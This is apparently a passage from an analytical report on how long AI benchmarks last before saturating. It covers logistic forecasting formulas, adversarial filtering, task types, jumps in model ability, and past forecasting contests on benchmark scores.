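The time from a given first score to 90% grows by the same factor, which is about 1.4 for a standard deviation of 1.7 and about 2.2 for a standard deviation of 3.4. The table shows three benchmarks that start at 10%.

| Standard deviation of item difficulty | Score after one year | Score after two years | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 2.0 |
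| 1.7 | 35% | 71% | 2.8 |
| 3.4 | 23% | 44% | 4.5 |

A standard deviation of 3.4 is a very wide spread. A model that solves an average item half the time would solve an item one standard deviation harder only about 3% of the time.

A mixed benchmark lasts longer, but it compares models less precisely unless its builder adds items. Two leading models will both solve most of the easy items and both fail most of the hard ones, so only the items in between help to separate them. Around a score of 50%, the benchmark needs about 1.4 or 2.2 times as many items to separate the same two models, even if testers compare them item by item.

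FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, seems to show the effect of spread. It has three tiers, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives these scores for the best model and the best open-source model at launch:

| Tier | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 13.4% | 3.8% | 1.4 |
| Main | 34.3% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Extended | 51.8% | 37% | 0.6 |

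If the tiers had the same slope, the gap in log-odds between these two models would be the same on each. The gap on Extended is less than half as large as on Diamond, which suggests that Extended has a much flatter curve. If scores on Diamond rose by 2.2 log-odds a year, they would reach 90% in about 1.8 years. Scores on Extended would take about 2.2 years, although they start 38 points higher. Two models are too few to establish this difference in slope, but the example shows why a builder shouldn't predict how long a benchmark will last from the first score alone.

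A benchmark's curve can be flat because of a high guessing floor rather than a wide spread of difficulty. WinoGrande's slope of 1 implies growth of only 0.55 log-odds a year, and at that rate a score would take eight years to go from 10% to 90%. But its questions have two options, so a model that guesses gets about 50%. This squeezes the scores into the top half of the scale, which flattens the fitted curve.

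### What the formula assumes

The formula treats capability as one number, but models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The single number still explains 81% of the variation, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The risk of a poor prediction is greater for a narrow benchmark, because developers may improve the one skill it tests much faster than the rest.

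It also assumes steady growth. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change once, the best fit showed capability growing by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. For a benchmark with a slope of 4 that starts at 10%, the lifespan is 3.1 years at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one. A builder who used the slower rate to make a forecast in early 2024 would have overestimated that lifespan by a year and a half, even with a perfect estimate of difficulty.

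Faulty items are another problem, because the curve assumes that models can reach 100%. If the true ceiling is 92%, scores that start at 10% take about 2.7 years to reach 90%, instead of 2.0. If the ceiling is 90% or lower, scores never reach 90%.

The least certain assumption is the shape of the curve at very low scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did. On the straight line, going from 1% to 90% takes 2.2 years, only 11% longer than the 2.0 years it takes to go from 10% to 90%. On the logistic curve, going from 1% to 90% takes 3.1 years. Most of the benefit of starting at 1% therefore depends on the logistic curve being right at very low scores, where the data don't favor it over the straight line.

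### Starting near zero

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, advises builders to make the first scores as low as possible. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* summarises his advice as saying that a benchmark that launches with a top score of 80% is already dead, and that frontier models should start between 0.1% and 10%. The formula supports this advice, since it predicts that scores starting at 80% will reach 90% in less than five months, while scores starting in the recommended range will take two to four years. Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, because they saturated too quickly.

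Press, quoted in Chen's *State of Benchmarks*, goes further and asks for benchmarks on which models would score "-200% at launch", meaning that models could become three times better and still score zero. Such a benchmark would last, but nobody could say for how long, because a score of zero doesn't show how far the models are from solving the items. If a model fails all of 100 items, its true score is probably below 3%. At 2.2 log-odds a year, the benchmark should then last at least 2.6 years, but this estimate has no upper limit.

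Adding easier versions of the questions can make a very hard benchmark more informative. On ZeroBench, a set of questions about images, every model scored 0% with one attempt per question. With five attempts, most models got between one and three questions right. ZeroBench also splits its questions into 334 subquestions, and the best model answered 24% of these correctly. The subquestion scores separate the models from the start, and increases in these scores can show whether models are getting closer to answering the full questions.

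A very low score can also mean that the test is unfair. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* raises this possibility for ProgramBench, a software benchmark whose automatically generated tests check some behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention. Scores on such a benchmark could stay near zero for years without measuring anything useful.

Some new benchmarks still start with scores that are low but informative. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. The formula predicts that the benchmark will last 1.9 years, until autumn 2028, if its slope is typical and progress doesn't speed up.

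### Experts, working time and current models

The first score on a benchmark shows how hard it is for today's models. Builders also describe difficulty in other ways, some of which are more useful for predicting how long the benchmark will last.

Comparing models with experts makes a score easy to interpret, but it doesn't help much in predicting when models will catch up. GPQA's experts started far ahead, for example, yet a model passed them within ten months. Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models, and the reverse also happens. SimpleBench, one of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data, consists of text questions on which people without special training outscored frontier models when it came out.

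An expert standard can still be a meaningful target. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. This shows that these models had not reached the target, but to predict when models might, testers would also need to know how far short each model fell and how fast the gap was closing.

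Human working time is more promising because it can be linked to a trend. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Growth of 0.55 units a year in estimated capability corresponds to a 7.6-fold annual increase in the time horizon, or a doubling about every four months.

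This gives a builder a rough forecast before any model has solved any of the tasks. If the tasks take people ten times as long as the best model's current time horizon, models should reach 50% in about 14 months. If the tasks take 100 times as long, it should take about 27 months. Getting from 50% to 90% would take another year at 2.2 log-odds a year.

Working times also show the spread of difficulty. Chen notes in *State of Benchmarks* that 194 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take a person less than 15 minutes. When builders publish these times, readers can see how many tasks models are likely to solve early and how many should stay unsolved for longer.

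The forecast fails when the time a task takes a person doesn't predict how hard it is for a model. A task may take a person weeks because it is long, even if no step is hard. In MirrorCode, models rebuilt programs that would take an engineer weeks, and Epoch AI attributes results of this kind to very precise specifications, which let a model measure its progress as it works. A benchmark of week-long, precisely specified programming tasks could therefore have a very different lifespan from one of week-long, open-ended research tasks. METR's time horizons also come mostly from software tasks, so the trend may not apply to other kinds of work.

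Calibrating against current models is the most direct way to measure starting difficulty, since it gives the first score that the formula needs. It is also cheap, and builders can repeat it just before publication. But the measurement is unreliable when they use the same models both to choose the items and to report the benchmark's difficulty.

### Why filtered benchmarks can rise quickly

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the items that chosen current models get wrong. This guarantees a low first score but makes the test set look harder than it is, because the models got some of those items wrong by bad luck. A different model, or the same one on a second attempt, will often get them right.

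In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 gives an extreme example. A builder tests a model that gets 70% of the items right and keeps only the 30% it got wrong, so the model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If all the items were equally hard and the errors were pure chance, a new model of the same ability would score 70%. As shash42 acknowledges, some items are harder than others, so the actual jump should be smaller.

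How much smaller depends on how many models the builder uses. Suppose that 90% of the candidate items are of medium difficulty, so a typical frontier model solves each of them half the time, and 10% are very hard, with a success rate of 2%. The builder keeps an item only if several equally capable models all fail it. If the models' errors are independent, the results look like this:

| Models that must fail | Share of items kept | Expected score of a new, equally capable model |
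|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 41% |
| 3 | 21% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 13% |
| 10 | 8% | 3% |

With one model as the filter, the benchmark's real starting score is 41%, although it appears to be 0%. Starting from 41%, the formula predicts that the benchmark will last about 1.2 years. A builder who relied on the 0% score would expect it to last several years, and would then mistake the jump in scores at the next model release for a breakthrough in AI.

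In practice, models tend to fail the same items, so filtering with ten models works less well than it would if their errors were independent. Huang and colleagues' leave-one-out test, in which their strongest model scored 75.4%, is a better check. The formula should use the score of a model that took no part in the filtering.

Filtering also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong and the item stays in. Suppose 3% of the candidate items have wrong keys. After filtering, the share is about 9% if the model solves 70% of the correctly keyed items, and about 24% if it solves 90%. A better filtering model therefore produces a worse benchmark, unless experts check every surviving item. The wrong keys may also prolong the benchmark's life under the 90% definition, because they lower the score a model can get by answering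 correctly.

According to shash42, builders should try to raise the launch score themselves instead of aiming for the lowest possible one. They can improve the instructions or train a small model on similar items, for example, and should remove any shortcuts they find. This would also improve a lifespan forecast. If better instructions raise the first score from 10% to 30%, the predicted lifespan falls from 2.0 years to 1.4, and it is better to learn this before publication than a month later.

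### The record of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam collected questions from specialists in many fields, rejected those that frontier models could already answer (adversarial filtering), and then had experts review the rest. When it came out in January 2025, the best models scored just under 10%. Frontier models gained about 30 percentage points over the following year, and the best score in Anthropic's comparison of June 2026 was about 65%.

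The formula suggests that ordinary progress can explain most of this rise, although it looks like the rapid rise that filtering can cause. Going from 10% to 65% in 17 months is a gain of about 2.0 log-odds a year, slightly below the middle value of 2.2. At that middle value, a benchmark that started at 10% would have risen by 40 points in its first year, not 30. The 30-point gain seems dramatic because scores were passing through the steep middle part of the curve. If filtering produced an artificial jump, most of it had probably happened before the builders published the first scores.

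The latest scores are hard to compare. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 as the best result without tools such as web search. The article is from November 2026, but the figure is for an older model and is well below the 65% from June, so it probably understates what the best models can do. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports results on the exam's replacement, HLE-Diamond, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads and GPT-6.2 Astra is second.

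At 2.0 log-odds a year, the best score on the original exam would pass 90% in spring 2027, a little over two years after its release. Errors in the answer key could delay or prevent this. If FutureHouse's estimate that about 29% of the answers conflict with published research applied to the whole exam, a score of 90% would be nearly impossible. But Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* gives a similar figure, 30%, for the chemistry and biology answers only. If those subjects make up a fifth of the exam and the other answers are correct, the ceiling is about 94%, and a model could still reach 90%, but several months later.

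### Expert-written and crowdsourced questions

Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks written by people to last longer than synthetic ones, which a program or language model generates. They argued that people write more varied questions, while generated ones tend to have hidden patterns that models can learn. But the result they emphasise is that, among human-written benchmarks, those written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, whose questions come from many paid or volunteer contributors. In the abstract, they present expert authorship as a property that makes benchmarks resist saturation.

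The body of the paper is more cautious. The groups differed significantly in age (p = 0.0017), with crowdsourced benchmarks older on average, but this p-value doesn't measure whether authorship affects saturation. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated "at comparable ages", but they give no saturation rates for the two groups and no significance test. Their joint regression included authorship, but they name only age and test size as having consistent effects.

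Comparing crowdsourced and expert-written benchmarks of the same age is difficult with this sample. Crowdsourcing was the usual way to build language benchmarks in the late 2010s, when researchers made SQuAD and CommonsenseQA, while many of the expert-written sets, such as GPQA and FrontierMath, date from 2023 or later. The comparison therefore has to rely on the few old expert-written benchmarks and the few recent crowdsourced ones, so one or two unusual cases could decide the result.

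The paper names two expert-written benchmarks that have stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but both are doubtful examples. One is BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe BIG-Bench as crowdsourced in their review of earlier work. Other researchers had already called BIG-Bench Hard saturated, with the best models close to a perfect score. It may look unsaturated in this study only because its leaderboard lacks recent models.

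The other example is ARC-AGI, whose entry in the list of benchmarks cites both the original 2019 paper and a 2025 paper on the second version, which is a different test. If the study combined the first version's release date with the second version's scores, a new benchmark would look like one that had lasted for years. Chen says in *State of Benchmarks* that the first version lasted five years, but that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% on the second within a year. Experts wrote both versions, so authorship can't explain the difference.

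The synthetic benchmarks don't settle the original hypothesis either. Fully synthetic benchmarks currently have low saturation, the opposite of what Akhtar and colleagues expected, but these benchmarks are relatively recent. The paper rightly draws no causal conclusion. Language models today may also write much harder questions than programs could a few years ago, so even a lasting difference might reflect better models rather than synthetic authorship.

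Models have improved rapidly even on the newest expert-written benchmarks. Specialists wrote both GPQA Diamond and Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because it had saturated, and OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 the same month.

If expert-written benchmarks last longer, the most likely reason is that experts write harder questions. An expert-written benchmark that starts at 10% should reach 90% a year later than a crowdsourced one that starts at 50%, even if authorship has no effect of its own. Akhtar and colleagues could test this because they recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper (6.9% for MATH and 38.8% for GPQA, for example), but they do not list it among their regression's predictors. Adding it would show whether expert-written benchmarks still last longer than crowdsourced ones that were equally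 hard at the start.

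## Which kinds of task have lasted longer

Tests of knowledge, science and software repair seem to last about equally long when they start at the same score and time. Competition mathematics tests may saturate sooner, and tests with very long programming tasks later, but the evidence comes from only seven benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues did not include the kind of task among their six hypotheses, and they excluded tests with images, which rules out most tests of computer use. Nobody appears to have published a comparison that matches benchmarks on both starting score and release date.

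### A rough match on starting score and date

The table below gives annual gains in log-odds for seven benchmarks. This measure allows a fair comparison between benchmarks that started at different scores. The MMLU scores and the SWE-bench Verified trend come from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which found that the odds of a successful repair rose 5.8-fold a year.

The last two columns also adjust for release date, using Ho and colleagues' finding that capability growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. For MATH, 37 of the 49 months came before that change, so capability grew by an average of 0.43 units a year. Multiplying MATH's gain by 0.69/0.43 estimates what the gain would have been at the later pace.

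| Benchmark | Kind of task | Change in best score | Log-odds gained per year | At the pace since April 2024 | Years from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual knowledge | 43.9% (2020) to 86.4% (March 2023) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 39% (November 2023) to 92% (November 2025) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 10% (January 2025) to 65% (June 2026) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
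| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | Trend from October 2024 to July 2026 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 6.9% (March 2021) to 99.2% (April 2025) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 1% (March 2023) to 91% (August 2025) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| MirrorCode | Rebuilding whole programs | About 30% to 56% in the year before launch | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

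The gains for MMLU and GPQA Diamond include a correction for guessing. Before the adjustment for date, MMLU scores seem to have risen about half as fast as those on most of the other benchmarks. The adjustment removes this gap, so MMLU probably lasted longer more because progress was slow in the early 2020s than because factual knowledge is hard for models.

Competition mathematics still stands out, but the adjustment may exaggerate the difference. It applies the same speed-up in progress to every kind of task, while the reasoning models of late 2024 helped most with mathematics. MirrorCode's slow rise may come from the wide range of program sizes in the test, and its 30% starting point is only an estimate.

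Benchmarks of the same kind can have very different lifespans. GSM8K and MATH are both mathematics tests from 2021, but GSM8K reached 90% within 26 months, while MATH may have taken up to 49. GPQA Diamond took 24 months to reach 90% and SWE-bench Verified took at most 22, though they test quite different skills.

### From short functions to whole repositories

Researchers have compared more kinds of task in coding than in any other field. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) tracked how well selected coding benchmarks separated the leading models between 2022 and 2026, measured by the standard deviation of the ten best scores among models from the previous 12 months. HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short functions, lost most of their separation early. LiveCodeBench kept its separation into 2026, as did SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot, which test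 longer programming work.

This suggests that benchmarks with longer tasks last longer, but Hudson did not match the benchmarks on starting score or release date. The 12-month window also makes benchmarks with fast-rising scores look healthier than they are. If the odds of success rise 5.8-fold a year, a best score of 60% at the start of the window becomes 90% by the end. The ten best scores can then be far apart even if models released in the same month are tied. This may explain why SWE-bench Verified looks healthy in Hudson's data, although Dong and colleagues could not separate the top ten agents on its public leaderboard.

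Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, where they ran 54 benchmarks as agent tasks. The best models scored above 90% on 13 of them. Short coding problems and programming contests were close to saturation, and scores for repairing software were rising quickly. Making software run faster, which the benchmark GSO tests, was still hard.

Part of GSO's difficulty may come from its scoring. Running times vary so much that the benchmark's own reference solutions pass only 87.3% of the tasks, so a model that matched them would not reach 90%. Faulty tasks are common elsewhere too. When Shi and colleagues selected hard tasks for a new benchmark, their reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. So a kind of task can seem long-lasting because its tests are unreliable.

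*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared software repair with science questions, using 34 models released up to March 2026. The five best models on SWE-benchVerified were within 1.3 points of each other, but their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points. At first sight, only the science test still seemed able to separate the leading models.

But Amin chose the five models by their SWE-bench scores, which makes those scores look unusually close. Chance alone would typically spread the SWE-bench scores of five equally good models, picked in advance, over about four points. This selection doesn't similarly limit the spread of their GPQA scores. Models with the same SWE-bench score typically differ from Amin's trend line by about eight points on GPQA, so five of them would usually span more than nine points. Choosing the five best models on GPQA instead might well have reversed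 the result. The bunching on SWE-bench Verified was also temporary, as Anthropic's June 2026 score showed.

### Computer use and long agent tasks

Computer-use benchmarks have not clearly saturated. The best OSWorld score that Stanford HAI reports is still a little below the human score, and its harder successor, OSWorld2, leaves far more room for improvement. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents operate computers, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only five OSWorld2 tasks at all three effort settings, and Kimi K3 completed none at all three. These are not the strongest models, and success at every setting is a strict requirement, so the results are weak evidence of how long OSWorld2 will last.

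METR's time horizon could put different kinds of task on a common scale, because it measures difficulty in human working time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). However, METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to vary greatly in other domains.

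A domain can differ from software in its current horizon, its growth rate or both. Suppose the horizon for computer use is a tenth as long as for software. If it doubles every 131 days, as the software horizon does, computer use is about 14 months behind, and a benchmark with tasks of a given length will last that much longer. If it doubles every 196 days, the same tenfold rise takes 21 months. A single low score does not show how fast the horizon is growing, so a builder needs scores from several dates.

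Long tasks may also last longer when they are scored more like real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. But both make a benchmark harder from the start, so its starting score should already reflect that difficulty.

### Three jumps in ability

On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham described three sudden improvements, each of which made a group of similar benchmarks too easy:

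| Jump | Tasks that became easy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models at about the level of GPT-4 | Simple question answering and language puzzles | GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023 |
| Reasoning models, starting with o1 | Some mathematics tests | OTIS Mock AIME rose from 10% in July 2024 to 91% in August 2025 |
| Coding agents that work reliably | Software tasks that builders had expected to be hard | Models could rebuild many of MirrorCode's programs before its release |

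Burnham described the jumps only in general terms, and the examples come from benchmark records. Burnham's account helps explain why several tests sometimes fail at once. If a new training method enables models to solve one contest-mathematics test, they will probably solve others of similar difficulty.

The groups are not clear-cut, though. GSM8K is a mathematics test, but it was saturated along with the easy question-answering tests. GPQA Diamond scores rose sharply with o1, yet the test remained useful for another year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly or fully saturated three tests, one each in advanced mathematics, unfamiliar games and computer security. A jump can therefore leave a benchmark useful even when it seems to belong to the affected group, or saturate several kinds of test at once.

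### Sixty benchmarks are fewer than sixty cases

If one jump in model ability saturates several benchmarks, their lifespans are not independent. Suppose a new model saturates three mathematics tests in September 2024. The tests came out in September 2021, September 2023 and June 2024, so they lasted 36, 12 and 3 months. These lifespans differ only because the release dates do, but an analyst might conclude that mathematics benchmarks are becoming less durable, or credit the oldest test's design for its long life.

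Statisticians allow for related cases by calculating an effective sample size. For $n$ benchmarks in equal groups of $m$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the lifespans of two benchmarks in the same group. The table applies this to 60 benchmarks in four groups of 15. The last column shows how far apart the average lifespans of two groups must be for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if individual lifespans have a standard deviation of 12 months.

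| Correlation within a group | Effective number of benchmarks | Detectable difference between two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12 months |
| 0.1 | 25 | 19 months |
| 0.3 | 12 | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 8 | 35 months |

Nobody appears to have estimated the real correlation, but even a moderate value of 0.3 would make any difference smaller than 28 months undetectable, and most of the known lifespans are shorter than that. Adding benchmarks would barely help. With 1,000 of each kind, the smallest detectable difference would still be about 26 months, because the new benchmarks depend on the same few jumps. Researchers would need to wait for more jumps to occur and collect data from them.

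A better analysis would record the calendar month in which each benchmark saturated and allow the chance of saturation to change after each jump. Researchers would have to date the jumps without using the benchmarks they wanted to explain, or the argument would be circular.

### Scores that rise together

If models improved at everything at the same speed, the kind of task would affect how long a benchmark lasts only through its difficulty. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives some support for this. Accuracy generally rose over time on its science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks, and the easier ones approached saturation.

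Principal component analysis is a common way to measure how closely benchmark scores are linked. Its first component is the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. If that component explains 100% of the variation, one number fully describes each model's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports this percentage for well-known question and coding tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) repeats the analysis for recent frontier models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does so for a larger group. *Messier* (2026) covers agent benchmarks in programming, research, office work, computer use and function calling (giving commands to other software).

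| Source | Data | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models in 2026 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Messier* | 55 models, 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 55% |
| *Messier*, using ranks within each benchmark | Up to 169 models, 9 to 28 benchmarks | 25% to 34% |

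The first three figures are high enough that kinds of task can differ only a little, but they are probably high partly because the samples mix weak and strong models, and a recent large model beats an old small one at almost everything. The agent results allow for much larger differences. The lowest figures may understate the link, because *Messier* included benchmarks with results from as few as five models, and data that sparse can hide a shared pattern.

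There are signs that models have become more specialised. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the later figure comes from only four models, and four models with completely unrelated scores would give about 60% on average. Ho and colleagues cite firmer evidence from an analysis by Burnham, which found a second component that combines strong coding with weak mathematics and vision, a profile common among Claude models.

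Such specialisation affects lifespans less than it affects rankings. One model scoring 90% is enough to end a benchmark's lifespan, so a developer that is strong at coding can reach that score on a coding test at about the same time as another developer reaches it on a mathematics test. Specialisation matters more when a lifespan depends on whether the test can still distinguish several leading models.

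Benchmarks with a shared component can still end at different times. Scores on an easy and a hard test can rise together for years while one is near 100% and the other near zero. The correlations suggest that a builder who already knows the starting score and the usual rate of progress will learn only a little more from knowing the kind of task.

### What task type predicts before and after a jump

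Before a jump, the kind of task may help show whether a benchmark can reach 90%. Majumdar proposes a limit of 100% for a fully specified program or a formal proof. The prompt for a factual question may lack information, but a search tool can supply it. Readers' tastes set a limit on creative writing that no tool can remove, so some writing tests may plateau permanently. The theory does not give the limit for any particular benchmark.

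Task type is much less useful for predicting when scores will jump. Scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 1% to 10% in the 16 months to July 2024. If the log-odds had kept rising at that pace, reaching 90% would have taken another 29 months, but it took at most 13. A builder could not have predicted from the test's subject, contest mathematics, that reasoning models were about to arrive.

A builder can still account for the risk of a jump when making a forecast. Suppose jumps happen once a year on average, and each affects one of five kinds of task at random. A given kind then has a 33% chance of at least one jump within two years. The rate of jumps and the number of kinds are guesses, and one model can affect several kinds at once, but the calculation shows why a forecast should include a substantial chance of an early end.

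After a jump, builders can test the new model directly. Burnham recommends trying a task by hand before building a benchmark around it, and releasing a few of the harder items early to see whether models solve them. If models solve them, other benchmarks of the same kind and difficulty probably won't last much longer either. But builders should check each one, because a test that looks similar may still last, as GPQA Diamond did after o1.

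## What forecasters expected of hard benchmarks

A benchmark builder who can't foresee the next jump in ability could ask people with a good forecasting record. Several groups have predicted scores on hard benchmarks since 2021, and many of their questions now have answers. Most groups underestimated progress, in some cases by years. The best result, from a survey for 2025, was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. But nearly all the questions were about the best score on a fixed date, and few covered several benchmarks at once, so there is much less evidence on whether people can predict which benchmarks will last longest.

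### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which Steinhardt's group had helped to build. The other two tested vision. In Something Something v2, a model must recognise actions in short videos, and in the robust version of CIFAR-10, it must classify small photos altered to fool it.

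| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Only the robustness benchmark moved more slowly than they had predicted.

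The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model whose developers published the result on the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7%, so if the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The longer forecast is harder to excuse. The same forecasters expected models to score 21% on MATH in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so models reached roughly the 2025 score three years early. This is the error that matters for predicting a benchmark's lifespan, and moving the deadline by a day would not change it.

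The contest's design may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without that limit. The score of 50.3% was still around the 75th percentile of what Samotsvety expected for 2026.

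Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts for June 2023, including his own from July 2022. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The forecasting website Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but missed MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt said at the time that their median was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%.

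When Steinhardt reviewed his reasoning, he found that he had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score but had forgotten that developers also train larger models on more data. A participant in the forecasting commented on his review that they had not answered the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Developers and their testers can therefore know that a benchmark is close to saturation well before outside forecasters do.

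### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The organiser's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

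| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, the experts' benchmark forecasts were not bad, since events with a probability of 25% should happen a quarter of the time, and the experts gave QuALITY's result nearly even odds. The superforecasters did considerably worse.

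If the four outcomes in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, so anyone who underestimated the next generation of models would have been wrong on all four questions. The table is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve, but weak evidence that they misjudged each test separately.

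The superforecasters erred partly because they didn't know the latest results. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, and notes that they later raised their forecasts. The AI experts ended the tournament with a median forecast of 80% for 2024.

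The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Across all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

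### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Most of the 421 participants were AI Digest readers. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

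OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which changed the highest known score on three of the benchmarks. In the table below, RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning tasks on which a score of 1 represents a human expert's result, and Cybench uses tasks from professional computer-security competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
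| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These errors are small compared with those of 2021, and each amounts to about six months or less. If the log-odds rose evenly over the year, Cybench reached its forecast score about six months early and OSWorld about three months early. SWE-bench Verified reached its forecast score less than six months late, since Anthropic reported 95.5% in June 2026.

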